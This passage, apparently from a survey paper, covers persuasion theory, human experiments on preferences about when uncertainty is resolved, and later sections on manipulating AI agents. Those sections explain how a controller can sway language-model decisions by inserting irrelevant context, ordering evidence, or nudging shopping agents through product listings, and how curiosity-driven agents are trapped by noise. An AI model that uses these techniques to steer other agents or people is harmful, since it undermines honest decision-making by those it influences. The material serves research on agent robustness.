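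The option to refuse messages also protects people who merely find them a nuisance. In the first example, the receiver scores 36 with or without the Monday test, so she gains nothing by listening. If listening lowers her score by 1, the controller must make up for that by letting fewer losing gambles through, and its success rate falls from 83% to 81%. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) studies persuasion that takes time and effort. A sender who finds the effort too great may accept a lower chance of success to finish sooner.

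A receiver who wants to wait can use a filter to block early news. Ann could hold her emails until Friday because the firm had no other way to reach her, so a threat to tell her on Tuesday no longer works. This doesn't always hurt the controller. If it wants her to gamble but cannot promise silence, her filter keeps the news from her, and the controller's success rate rises from 47% to 75%. A filter doesn't help a receiver who wants news early, because it can't produce news that the controller is holding back.

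The filter has to hide the existence of a message as well as its contents. Ann knows that only an offer can arrive before Friday, so if the filter notified her on Tuesday that it had caught a message, she would know she had the job.

If the controller calls only the winners on Tuesday, the losers will infer from the lack of a call that they lost. Calling only the winners therefore cannot please a receiver who wants to wait, but it saves the controller money when a receiver wants early news, because the controller doesn't need to call the losers.

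Leaks from other people also limit what a controller can do. If the receiver who wants to wait thinks there is a 50% chance that someone else will tell her the result on Tuesday, her threshold rises from 0.40 to about 0.53, and the best test succeeds 56% of the time instead of 75%. The controller needs everyone else's cooperation to keep the result secret, though it can deliver early news by itself. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) describes a sender who plans for such leaks when choosing what to disclose.

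Even with the Tuesday promise, the averaging constraint means the receiver in the first example gambles at most 83% of the time. Repeating a signal doesn't help the controller if she updates correctly. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies a receiver whose belief moves only part of the way toward the correct belief and gets closer each time she sees the same information. Her beliefs also average to the prior, but a controller may be able to influence her by repeating a signal.

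### Choosing what to know and what to rule out

A receiver can also use the controller's methods to choose her own information, with no one else's aims involved. In *Essays in Microeconomic Theory*, Erica Liu (2022) considers someone who gives too much weight to the present and later finds that she has saved too little. Before deciding how much to save, this person can choose what she will learn about the economy. Liu finds that such a person sometimes saves more if she doesn't know exactly what conditions will be.

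She can also give up options. Suppose a client can choose between two funds or put her money in her adviser's savings account. One fund will earn her $100 and the other nothing, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The account pays $60. The adviser knows which fund is better. He earns $10 if she uses the account, $5 if she picks the better fund and nothing if she picks the worse one. He says nothing, and she takes the $60. If she rules out the account in advance, he earns the most by telling her which fund is better, and she gets $100.

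*Revealed Persuasion* (Jakobsen, 2024) shows that, unless the receiver's and controller's interests are identical or completely opposed, the receiver would gain by removing one or more options from some sets. In the same cases, extra public information can hurt her, because the controller may respond by disclosing less. Jakobsen also considers receivers who overestimate how closely the controller's interests match their own. They expect to do better than they will, so they may see no need to restrict their options.

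### Misjudging the receiver

All these policies push the receiver just far enough to change her choice, so a controller that misjudges her may get nothing. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) illustrates this with a job candidate who is qualified with probability 0.5. The candidate chooses who will write her references, and she values a long-term contract at 1, a short-term one at 0.1 and a rejection at 0. The recruiter rejects her if he knows she is unqualified. If he knows she is qualified, he is indifferent between the two contracts and, by assumption, gives her the long one.

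If her references reveal the truth, she expects 0.5. But if the recruiter prefers the short contract even slightly, he never offers the long one, and every set of references gets her less than 0.1. A candidate who prepares for the worst would choose references that make a short contract as likely as possible, but one who wants to minimize her regret would not, because she might miss the chance of a long one.

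Gradwohl and colleagues prove that, for almost all payoffs, a tiny error about the receiver's preferences changes the controller's gain only slightly. In the first example, a controller unsure of the exact threshold can aim for 0.37 instead of 0.36 and still succeed 81% of the time.

Their result doesn't cover large errors, such as mistaking someone who doesn't care about timing for someone who does. A test that raises p to 0.36 never persuades a receiver who needs 0.6, even with a promise of early news. A test that raises it to 0.6 persuades both kinds of receiver, but only half the time. If the controller can't tell them apart, it should rely on the taste for early news only if more than 60% of receivers have that taste as strongly as in the example. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) found that most of their subjects did not care when they learned how much they would consume. With receivers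 like these, the controller should use the ordinary test, which raises p to 0.6.

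## Experiments on how people want uncertainty resolved

Experimenters measure these tastes by giving people a gamble, making sure people cannot use any information about it, and asking how they want to hear the result. The answers depend partly on how the experimenter describes the gamble.

### One gamble, two descriptions

Suppose a woman has an even chance of winning a prize and will get a clue now and the result in half an hour. An experimenter can describe this as a compound lottery, in which a first draw now determines her odds in a second draw later. Or he can tell her that a computer has already determined whether she has won and will give her a clue now and the result later. Her possible beliefs and their probabilities are the same under both descriptions, so none of the theories in the earlier sections distinguishes between them.

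Nielsen (2020), in *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, found that people's preferences about when uncertainty resolves depend on how it is described. Participants who saw a compound lottery preferred later resolution, while those who saw information about an outcome that was already determined preferred earlier resolution. Participants were willing to pay to avoid information under the first description and to get it under the second. Nielsen found no aversion to gradual resolution under either description.

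A controller that also chooses how to describe the gamble could therefore change the receiver's preference to suit itself. If it can only disclose the result on Friday, it should present the gamble as a draw that is still to come. If it wants to sell early news, it should present the result as already settled. It might even charge her twice if a new description changes her preference. She could pay for early news about a settled result, hear the gamble redescribed as two draws, and then pay again to postpone the news. This would work only if she overlooked that it was the same gamble.

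Later evidence makes such schemes look unreliable. In *Timing and skewness of information revelation*, Diecidue, Langer and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments using both descriptions. The first ruled out the obvious explanation for the difference, that people want to know sooner once the outcome is fixed. In the third, on gambles with three possible outcomes, participants preferred early news under both descriptions. Zimmermann (2015) tested a gamble on three dice that nobody had yet thrown. By Gul and colleagues' account, 45% of his participants wanted all three thrown on the first day, 31% wanted one thrown each day, and 24% wanted all three thrown on the last day. The description may change how many people want to wait, but a controller cannot rely on it to make most people prefer waiting.

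### What people give up to know sooner

Money is an awkward prize for measuring a timing premium, because people who learn their income early can plan their spending. In *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty*, Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) used leisure instead. Their 61 participants, mostly students in Berlin, came to the laboratory three times over five weeks. Each of the last two sessions included 90 minutes split between watching YouTube and dragging sliders across a screen, a task the experimenters chose because it was annoying.

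A coin toss decided whether a participant got 85 or 5 minutes of YouTube in the last session. She could have the coin tossed at the end of the first session or at the start of the last one. The early toss came with 50 minutes of YouTube in the middle session, and the experimenters varied how much came with the late toss. Her expected total with the early toss was 95 minutes, so if she chose it when the late toss offered ten more, she was giving up the equivalent of 10.5% of that total to learn the result five weeks sooner.

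On average, participants gave up 4.5%, or about four minutes, but the median was zero. About 59% had a premium below 2%, 26% were between 2% and 10%, and 15% were above 10%, including two people who would have given up more than a third. Nobody strongly preferred the late toss. The receiver with φ(x) = x²/100, who would give up 29% of her prize to hear on Tuesday instead of Friday, would have been among the participants most eager to learn early.

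The calibrated premia of around 30% are far higher, but they are for resolving a lifetime of persistent risk, while the experimental premia are for resolving a coin toss about one afternoon. A fairer test is whether the theory can predict each person's premium from her other preferences. Meissner and Pfeiffer used 42 further choices to estimate each participant's risk aversion and willingness to shift leisure between dates, then put the estimates into the Epstein-Zin formula. The predicted premia had no significant correlation with the measured ones. In the published version, *Measuring preferences over the temporal resolution of consumption uncertainty* (2022), the correlation is negative.

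An earlier experiment by Brown and Kim, *Do Individuals Have Preferences Used in Macro-Finance Models*, produced results closer to the theory. Most of their participants preferred early resolution, and most were risk-averse enough that the formula predicts this preference. Meissner and Pfeiffer object that earlier experiments paid in money, so participants may have wanted early news to help them plan. Also, even if a formula correctly predicts which timing most people prefer, it may not predict how much any of them would pay for it.

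### Boxes that open one at a time

Gul and colleagues ran their box experiment with 125 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. Each participant faced four problems, which varied whether one or two of the three boxes contained $10 and whether the boxes opened together or a minute apart. When the boxes opened together, she chose whether to open them immediately or after two minutes. When they opened one at a time, she chose whether her own box opened first, so that she learned her result immediately, or last.

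With one prize, opening her own box last gives her gradual good news and sudden bad news, as in the box-by-box version of the earlier example. With two prizes, the good news is sudden and the bad news is gradual. If the first box is empty, she knows she has won, and if it contains a prize, her chance falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

The experimenters then offered each participant between 1 and 50 cents to switch. Depending on the problem, 16% to 25% of participants switched for one cent, which the experimenters counted as indifference. About a third refused even 50 cents. The table covers only those who were not indifferent.

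| Prizes | Alternative to learning at once | Share who preferred to learn at once |
|---|---|---|
| One | Gradual good news, sudden bad news | 39% |
| Two | Gradual bad news, sudden good news | 59% |
| One | Everything after two minutes | 66% |
| Two | Everything after two minutes | 65% |

The gap between the first two rows is a problem for several theories. With one prize, a Kreps-Porteus agent whose φ runs from 0 to 1 gives learning at once a score of 1/3 and learning gradually a score of 2/3 × φ(1/2). With two prizes, the scores are 2/3 and 1/3 + 2/3 × φ(1/2). In both problems she prefers learning at once if φ(1/2) is below 1/2 and learning gradually if it is above, so she should choose the same way in both. Someone who enjoys suspense or surprise should also choose the same way in both, because her chance of winning in one problem changes as her chance of losing does in the other. Dillenberger's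 agent should never choose the gradual option over learning at once, and should not care about the two-minute delay.

News utility with diminishing sensitivity explains these choices better. Under the square-root formula with gains and losses weighted equally, the gradual option has a news utility of 0.08 with one prize, and learning at once has −0.11. With two prizes, the gradual option has −0.08 and learning at once has 0.11. But the formula does not explain why most people wanted the boxes opened early when they all opened together, since the news is the same size whether it comes early or late.

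### Peaks and troughs

Gul and colleagues explain all four results with *peak-trough utility*. It draws on a finding by the psychologists Fredrickson and Kahneman that people who look back on an experience remember its extremes and neglect its length. In the model, a receiver values a path of beliefs by her chance of winning at each date, with extra weight on the best and worst moments:

Value of a path = (1 − h − l) × average of v(chance) + h × v(highest chance) + l × v(lowest chance)

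Here v is an increasing function from 0 to 1, and h and l, which can be negative, are the weights on the peak and the trough. The agent averages this value over the possible paths.

With one prize there are three equally likely paths. If she learns at once, her highest chances of winning on these paths are 1, 1/3 and 1/3. If she learns gradually, they are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, because on one of the two losing paths her chance rises to 1/2 before falling to 0. The lowest chances are the same under both options. With two prizes, the highest chances are the same under both options, but learning gradually reduces the lowest chance on one path from 2/3 to 1/2. If v is linear, the gradual option therefore gains h/18 with one prize and loses l/18 with two.

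A slightly convex v adds a general preference for early news. For example, v(p) = p^1.1 with h = 0.2 and l = 0 reproduces the majority choice in all four problems. Such a person enjoys having had a good chance even if she loses. A controller can therefore make an unlikely win more attractive to her by keeping it possible for a while.

### When nobody knows the odds

*Preferences over timing of uncertainty under risk and ambiguity* (Zarate-Pina, 2021) differs from the other experiments in that half of the participants did not know their chances of winning. The participants were 121 students at University College London, who took part online for a chance to win £15. One group faced an urn with balls numbered from 1 to 100. The other group's urn also held 100 balls, but nobody knew their numbers. Participants could learn the result immediately, after 30 minutes, or in two steps, the first of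 which showed only whether the winning ball's number would be above or below a threshold.

When participants knew the odds, their attitude to the two-step version did not change significantly with their chance of winning. The paper's discussion describes them as about evenly split, but its abstract reports a majority strictly against gradual resolution. When they did not know the odds, about a third chose to learn at once if their chance of winning was roughly 10%, compared with about 80% if it was roughly 90%. A controller that keeps the odds vague should therefore reveal the outcome in steps when winning is unlikely and all at once when it is likely.

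Zarate-Pina suggests that people are optimistic about an unknown urn when they expect to lose and pessimistic when they expect to win. But the participants' attitudes to unknown odds, measured separately, did not predict who wanted gradual news. The standard models also fit the choices poorly. A person who judges every gamble by the worst possible urn should always reject the two-step version, because either answer to the first step can make her worst case worse. Only 3 of 61 participants did so, and three such models together account for barely 20% of the choices.

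The experiment also tested how strong people's preferences were by adding 50 pence to the prize for the option they had not chosen. Between 70% and 85% chose early over late resolution, but only 11% to 27%, depending on the odds, had a strict preference between the two. Far more people, 32% to 61%, had a strict preference between learning the outcome all at once and learning it in steps.

### Clues that can only bring certainty of a win

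A clue can show for certain that someone has won, or that they have lost. *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, by Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond, tested which kind of clue people prefer. In the main experiment, 700 participants at the University of Michigan each had a 50% chance of winning $10. An experimenter rolled a die and covered it with a cup, which one of the participants lifted about half an hour later. In the meantime, a computer could give each participant a clue about whether they had won.

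One clue, which is *positively skewed*, identifies half of the winners. With probability 1/4 she learns that she has won, and otherwise her chance falls to 1/3. Its *negatively skewed* mirror image identifies half of the losers. With probability 1/4 she learns that she has lost, and otherwise her chance rises to 2/3. Both clues spread her beliefs equally far, so they are equally good for the receiver with φ(x) = x²/100.

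| Choice | Participants | Share choosing the first option | Average premium for the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole truth now, or nothing | 79 | 70% | 7.6 cents |
| Positively or negatively skewed clue | 78 | 79% | 20.5 cents |
| Positively skewed clue, or nothing | 75 | 87% | 24.2 cents |
| Negatively skewed clue, or nothing | 57 | 72% | 11.3 cents |

Across this and a second experiment with 250 participants, between 67% and 81% preferred the positively skewed clue. A Kreps-Porteus agent can have this preference if her φ bends upward more and more steeply, as x³ does. But the box experiment suggests the opposite preference, since people there accepted delay for gradual good news and sudden bad news, which is negatively skewed. The square-root news formula gives the negatively skewed clue 0.21 and the positively skewed one −0.21. The peak-trough values that fit the Maryland students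 also favor the negatively skewed clue.

Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that the box experiment changed the odds of winning together with the skewness, which makes the result hard to interpret. That cannot be the whole explanation, because they varied the odds in another experiment and people still preferred positive skewness. Other differences could also matter. Participants in the box experiment chose between a skewed clue and the whole truth instead of between two skewed clues, waited two minutes instead of thirty, and watched boxes open instead of reading probabilities off a screen.

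People's preferences also depend on how the gamble is described. Diecidue and colleagues found that people who wanted gradual news preferred positively skewed news when they were learning about an outcome, but symmetric news when the same gamble was presented as a compound lottery. To make waiting pleasant, a controller would need to know which of these situations the receiver thinks she is in.

### People who would rather not know

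In the Michigan experiment, 30% of participants turned down the whole truth, but only 13% of a similar group turned down the positively skewed clue. Participants refused the negatively skewed clue almost as often as the whole truth, at 28%. In the second experiment, 54 people who had refused the whole truth chose between a positively skewed clue and a symmetric one that revealed even less. If they simply disliked information, they would have chosen the less revealing clue, but 56% chose the skewed one.

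Refusals are more striking when the news concerns a disease. Gul and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that people sometimes clearly prefer to learn late. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) studied testing for Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disorder, and Ganguly and Tasoff (2017) studied the demand for medical information. Zarate-Pina describes a study in which Lerman and colleagues (1996) offered free genetic tests to people from families with hereditary breast and ovarian cancer. Only 43% asked for their results, even though carriers can take steps to reduce their risk. Dread is the natural explanation, but patients might also worry about their insurance or their relatives.

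Masatlioglu and colleagues asked 626 people aged 40 or over about genetic tests for the risk of Alzheimer's disease, which some gene variants raise and others lower. Of these people, 28% would refuse a test that identified both of their variants, 29% would refuse one that looked only for the harmful variant, and 24% would refuse one that looked only for the protective variant. Among those who refused the full test, 19% would take the test for the protective variant and 4% would take the test for the harmful one. On average, this group wanted to be paid $40 to take the full test and $29 to take the one for the protective variant.

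The answers were hypothetical, and they show that the method has limits, since four in five of those who refused the full test would also refuse the gentler one. Results were similar for feedback on a real intelligence test. Of 600 people, 82.2% preferred full feedback on their rank to none. The researchers calculated that also offering feedback that could only confirm a high rank would raise the share who accepted some information to 86.5%. Most people who want to know want to know everything, so a doctor who wants to reach reluctant patients could add such a test to the usual one rather than replace it.

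Some people also wait because they enjoy hoping. Zarate-Pina cites an experiment by Kocher and colleagues (2014) in which a large minority strictly preferred a ticket for a later draw of a state lottery. In an experiment by Falk and Zimmermann (2016), people who faced a possible loss preferred to find out later if they had something else to do in the meantime. A controller that wants a receiver to accept a late result could therefore distract her with something to do, as well as promise silence.

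### Predicting one person's choices

A controller influences individuals, so it needs to know more than what most people prefer. In the Maryland data, only 12% of participants made the majority choice in all four problems. Another 19% wanted to learn at once every time, 11% always wanted to wait, and 16% never cared. Peak-trough utility can describe most of these people, but only if its weights differ from person to person, and the controller would have to discover them.

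*The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains* (Lee, Ngangoue and Schotter, 2024) tested whether a person's taste, inferred from one choice, carries over to another. The 200 participants saw three cards, such as 40, 60 and 80. A computer removed two of them, either together or one at a time with a 15-second pause, and the last card determined the payment. The numbers were amounts of money in one version, in credits worth 12.5 cents each, and percentage chances of winning 100 credits in the other. A Kreps-Porteus agent whose φ is convex throughout, or concave throughout, should make the same choice in both versions.

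Participants chose gradual removal 76% of the time when the cards showed amounts of money and 44% of the time when they showed probabilities. The correlation between a person's choices in the two versions was only 0.17, and 43% of participants mostly chose gradual removal for money but a single step for probabilities. Lee and colleagues suggest that people choose gradual removal because they hope to be left with a better pair of cards, and that amounts of money seem further apart to them than percentages do. In a version with four cards, participants lost interest in gradual removal once the best card was gone.

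People's preferences carry over between some situations. Lee and colleagues report that *Preferences for the Resolution of Risk and Ambiguity* (Brown, Guo and Je, 2022) found a positive correlation between people's timing preferences when they knew the odds and when they did not. In the second Michigan experiment, participants made several choices between positively and negatively skewed clues, and any two of a person's choices agreed 65% to 79% of the time. That is better than chance, but a controller that ignored the person's history and always predicted positive skewness would have been right 67% to 81% of the time.

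In most of these experiments, about two-thirds or more of participants preferred hearing the whole result early to hearing it all late, so the safest guess about a stranger is that she would too. But the preference was weak among the Michigan participants, who valued learning the whole result early at an average of 7.6 cents for a gamble worth $5, or 1.5%. A controller that promised them early news could expect to change a typical participant's choice only if she was already within a few cents of choosing the gamble.

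## AI systems as receivers

A software agent can take 60 points for certain or gamble on an even chance of winning 100. It usually takes the 60, but after a controller adds a sentence to its instructions, it gambles. The sentence may have given the agent relevant information, such as that its odds were better than it thought. It may have changed the agent's choice without giving it any reason to choose differently. Or the controller may have used the sentence to promise an early result to an agent that values early news. The agent cares how its uncertainty resolves only in the last case.

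### A test that separates the three

A tester can fix the odds at 50% and state them in every version. The prize is paid at the end of a ten-step session, and the agent has nothing else to decide during it. The tester varies one sentence, promising the result at either step 2 or step 10. The agent chooses before any result arrives, so it learns nothing about its own chances. In a control version, the same sentence is about another player's gamble.

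| What the tester adds | Agent that uses only relevant information | Agent swayed by context | Agent that values early news |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true hint that its odds are 75% | Gambles more | May change either way | Gambles more |
| A promise to reveal its own result early | No change | May change either way | Gambles more |
| The same promise about another player's result | No change | May change either way | No change |

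The tester should say that a coin toss sets the date, so that the agent does not take an early date as a sign of good odds. The agent must have no later use for the result, or it might accept a worse option to learn the result, as the shop owner does with the consultant. Swapping the order of the options and rewording the promise would show whether the agent responds only to the wording. People's preferred date can reverse when an experimenter describes the same gamble differently, so the test needs both descriptions.

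If the agent still gambles more when it expects early news, the tester can lower the prize to measure how much the agent values that news. A Kreps-Porteus φ that fits this value also predicts the lowest odds at which the agent will gamble with early news and with late news. If the agent really prefers early news, these predictions should hold without any new measurement to fit φ.

A tester can check whether an agent dislikes gradual news by promising to reveal the result in one step or in two. Both versions should state the overall odds. Otherwise, an agent that multiplies probabilities incorrectly would seem to care about the number of steps.

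### Rewards for surprise

Some artificial agents value unexpected observations because their designers reward them for it. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. If reward is rare, it may never find any, so designers often add a bonus for curiosity. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested a bonus based on prediction error. The agent learns to predict what it will see after each action, and it earns more when it sees something it thought unlikely:

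Bonus = −log(probability the agent gave to what it then saw)

The agent receives a reward of 3 bits for an event it predicted with probability 1/8, and none for an event it predicted with certainty. In practice, Burda and colleagues used the squared prediction error, which matches this formula if the errors follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread.

The agents did surprisingly well with only the bonus and no access to the score. One version outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and another discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. The agents learned to stay alive because dying sent them back to the start of the game, where they could already predict what would happen.

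The problem arises with events that the agent can never learn to predict. Suppose it finds a television that shows one of eight equally likely images each time it presses a button. The agent earns 3 bits for every press, however long it has been watching. It might earn 5 bits on its first visit to a new corridor and almost nothing once it has learned what is there. Over ten steps, the agent would earn 30 bits from the television and little more than 5 from the corridor.

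Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*. Burda and colleagues tested it in a maze of nine rooms with a reward for reaching the farthest one. An agent without curiosity never found the goal, while a curious agent usually learned to reach it every time. When they added a television and an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

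The television changed what the agent did without changing the maze or the reward for reaching the goal. A controller could do the same, and it would have more uncertainty to work with than a mystery novelist, whose supply is limited, because the television creates more with every press.

For a fixed fact, the timing of disclosure matters much less to this agent. If one of three boxes holds a prize and all three open together, the agent's bonus is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If they open one at a time, the agent earns an average of 0.918 bits from the first box and 0.667 from the second, for the same total. An agent that predicts accurately and does not discount the future is therefore indifferent between one-shot and gradual resolution, while one that discounts the future prefers to get the bits sooner. A controller would hold either agent's attention better by adding random images than by changing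 when it discloses the fact.

### Removing the trap

Later designs try to reward only what the agent can learn from. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, had the agent predict both the next image and how far off that prediction was likely to be. They then subtracted the expected noise from the bonus:

Bonus = squared prediction error − η × predicted variance

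The weight η sets how strongly the agent discounts noise. With η = 1, the agent gets no reward on average from a television with an average squared error of 4 and a predicted variance of 4. It gets an average reward of 3 from a new corridor with the same error but a predicted variance of 1.

In simulated buildings with four or six rooms, this agent and an ordinary curious agent explored about equally well when there was no television. With a television, the ordinary agent visited far fewer places, while the new one was almost unaffected. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, a television also trapped agents that used two earlier remedies. One of these remedies, random network distillation, gives the agent a bonus for images unlike those it has seen before, so a television with enough different images can still keep the agent watching.

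Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found an unintended trap in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the banks move to random places whenever the getaway car leaves the maze and comes back. A curious agent drove in and out endlessly, dropping dynamite that exploded at unpredictable moments. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so a designer who looked only at the score would have missed the trap. With the noise subtracted, the agent explored more of the maze but scored worse.

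Another remedy is to reward a surprise only if it differs from earlier ones. *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) gave the agent a memory of its past prediction errors and paid a bonus for errors that the memory could not reconstruct. In a maze where the agent could watch white noise at any time, this improved random network distillation by about 25%. The improved agent averaged a reward of about 0.9, compared with 0.85 for an agent with no curiosity, so the memory removed most of the harm but curiosity added little in that maze.

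Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, explain the problem in terms of the value of information. Watching the television produces large prediction errors, but nothing the agent sees there helps it earn more reward later. They propose paying the agent for increases in a running score K, which could measure how much it has learned:

Bonus = γ × (K now) − (K one step ago)

Here γ is the agent's discount factor, a number slightly below 1. Suppose K can never fall and has an upper limit. Watching television might raise K for a while, but once K stops rising, every action earns the same bonus, −(1 − γ) × K, and the television has no advantage. Lidayan and colleagues prove that with such a score, an agent cannot settle on behavior that earns more bonus at the expense of its real reward. The proof covers only the behavior the agent finally settles on, so a controller with a television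 might still slow the agent down before then.

### Building in a preference for early news

A designer who wanted an agent to care about when information is disclosed could give it recursive preferences. In a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of sequential decisions, the agent observes a state, acts, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A planning algorithm works backward from the end, valuing each state at the best available sum of today's reward and the average value of tomorrow's state. To give the agent recursive preferences, the designer replaces this average with a certainty equivalent.

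In the gamble on 100 points, the agent's state on Tuesday can be "won", "lost" or "not told yet", with values of 100, 0 and 50. Early disclosure leads to "won" or "lost" with equal probability, and late disclosure leads to "not told yet". An ordinary planner averages these values and gets 50 either way. A planner with the same φ as the receiver in the Monday gamble values early disclosure more highly, so like her it prefers the gamble to a safe 60 only if the news will come early. The controller's disclosure policy determines how the agent moves between states, so the planner treats it as part of the environment.

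*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) extends this method to agents whose tastes depend on what has happened to them, such as one that might become more cautious after a loss. Such an agent's planner would have to keep track of the whole past, which quickly becomes impossible. With two possible results per step, there are more than a million histories after 20 steps.

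Haskell solves this by merging histories whose differences don't affect the agent's preferences. Two histories count as the same if they end in the same state, the agent values each possible future plan the same after either one, and this remains true after any further step they share. If only the latest result affects the agent's caution, "lost, then won" and "won, then won" merge, and the planner has to remember only the latest result. Haskell proves that this is the smallest memory that still allows the backward calculation, and gives conditions under which a planner using it does as well as one that remembers everything.

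The method requires *dynamic consistency*. If the agent will prefer plan A to plan B tomorrow whatever happens, it must prefer A today. This rules out a patient who pays to move her test results forward and then pays again to move them back. The order of events can still influence a dynamically consistent agent. For example, if a loss makes an agent more cautious, a controller that wants it to gamble should offer the gamble before reporting the loss.

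Haskell's agent also has a fixed last date. Without one, the designer cannot start the calculation from the end and needs further conditions to guarantee a unique answer. For an agent with Epstein-Zin preferences, *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* states these conditions as restrictions on how the certainty equivalent of consumption grows.

### How context sways language models

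Developers do not write a φ into a language model, so only experiments can show whether it behaves as if it had one. No known experiment directly tests whether language models prefer early, late or gradual resolution. Most available experiments instead examine how models respond to information, including information that should not affect their choices.

In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) gave eight models 24 everyday decisions at work, such as whether to check an order once more. Before some decisions, the model read an account of failures, such as defects and delays, and before others it read an account of things going well. The table shows how often some of the models then chose the less cautious option.

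| Model | No account | After an account of failures | After an account of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 1% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41% | 1% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 20% | 65% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 45% | 40% | 69% |
| Average of all eight | 43% | 19% | 69% |

Each of the eight models usually chose the cautious option after the failures and the less cautious one after the successes. This experiment does not cleanly distinguish learning from being swayed, because a careful person might also double-check an order after reading about defects.

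In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues asked five models to find the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. The prices and specifications determined the right answer, and the reviews covered only other features, such as the packaging. Yet the reviews more than doubled the probability of a wrong choice. Praise for the wrong product raised that probability by 19 percentage points, and criticism raised it by 17. Most of the effect came from merely mentioning the product, so a seller could apparently promote a product even with negative reviews of its packaging.

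Irrelevant text also affected judgments of fact. After reading about everyday activities unrelated to wind power, all five models became more likely to accept false claims about wind power. Acceptance of false claims rose by 14 points more than acceptance of true ones. Part of that difference may arise because the models already accepted about 89% of the true claims, so that rate could not rise as much.

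The obvious safeguards did little. When one model reasoned at length before answering, the text swayed it more. Labeling the text as tool output did not change the general pattern in four of five models. A reminder to think critically reduced the effect of bad news by about 37% but slightly increased the effect of good news. Zheng and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, collecting the relevant facts first and then making the decision in a fresh conversation that contains only those facts.

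A model's own earlier answers can sway it too. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models to judge computer code, forum comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts on other items. Across 84,088 calls, the history shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. The shift was roughly twice as large on items the model was unsure about.

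The most useful result for a controller is that five earlier verdicts had the same effect as 50, and the position of the biased verdicts in a long conversation made no difference. A controller would therefore gain nothing by extending the conversation or waiting for the right moment. A user can avoid the problem by starting a new conversation for each item.

These results call for some caution. About 7% of the answers were too unclear to classify, and the effect would almost vanish if all of them had gone against it. The paper also defines its score so that a positive number means that a model followed its earlier verdicts, but it interprets negative averages as following. This inconsistency makes the direction of the shift harder to trust than its size.

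### The same evidence in pieces

To test whether gradual disclosure changes a model's opinion, an experimenter would write several messages in advance and send them either together or one at a time. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* reports a similar experiment, in which one model tried to persuade another of a claim in either one round or three, and the receiver gave its opinion on a scale from 1 to 7.

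| Receiver | Average gain after one round | Average gain after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, DeepSeek-R1 was the persuader in all three cases, and three rounds persuaded more than one each time. But the extra rounds also brought new messages, which the persuader could adapt to what had happened so far, so the paper leaves open whether splitting a fixed message across rounds would also persuade more. The receivers were small models, and the one that moved least after one round gained the most from the other two.

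In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) kept the total evidence fixed and changed its order. They took trials from London's Old Bailey, split the evidence into three rounds, and asked six models to convict or acquit after each round. The evidence that most favored conviction came first in one version and last in the other.

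After the first round, GPT-5 convicted 87% of the time in the first version and 22% in the second, even when instructed to follow Bayes's rule. The model had seen different evidence in each version, so this gap doesn't indicate an error. By the third round it had seen all the evidence in both versions, so a Bayesian would convict equally often in each. Cheng and colleagues report that all six models still convicted more often when the incriminating evidence came first.

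They attribute this to a habit of discounting later evidence that conflicts with an early impression. Their argument rests partly on a sharp fall in convictions when weak evidence followed strong evidence. This is weaker support, because a Bayesian would also convict less often if the later evidence favored the defense.

If the order effect is real, a controller could change a model's beliefs, and therefore its verdict, by scheduling the evidence, even if the model had no preference about timing. The test with the gamble avoids this problem because the agent chooses before it receives any evidence.

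A controller that writes the model's instructions can also change how the model updates. When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-5 to move just part of the way toward the Bayesian answer, its first-round conviction rate in the prosecution's order was only 26%, though they may have used different cases. They also trained three small models to follow prescribed updating rules. One model's average error on unfamiliar settings of those rules fell from 0.24 to 0.18. A developer who wants a receiver that is hard to manipulate could train it toward Bayes's rule in the same way.

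### Product listings written for machines

Sellers already have reasons to influence AI receivers, because shopping assistants now help choose what people buy. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) defines a *mecha-nudge* as a change in how choices are presented that influences AI agents without making the presentation worse for people. For example, a seller might add "high customer satisfaction" to a listing. This tells a person little if they can already see the reviews, but it may affect a shopping agent. Hidden commands that take over the agent do not count, because a nudge has to leave the agent's options open.

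Frey and Ethayarajh looked for such changes in more than six million listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. About one million dated from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. GPT-5-mini decided whether to select or pass on each listing. They then trained one model to predict that decision from the text and another to predict it without the text. The better the first did relative to the second, the more *usable information* the listing contained.

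Listings from after the release contained 0.143 bits more usable information than earlier ones. This is like raising the predicted probability of the actual decision by about a tenth, for example from 60% to 66%. When GPT-5-mini rewrote old listings without changing the facts, the gain was only 0.018 bits, so sellers' use of AI to polish their prose does not explain the result. Drug labels, which follow standard templates, showed no significant change over the same period.

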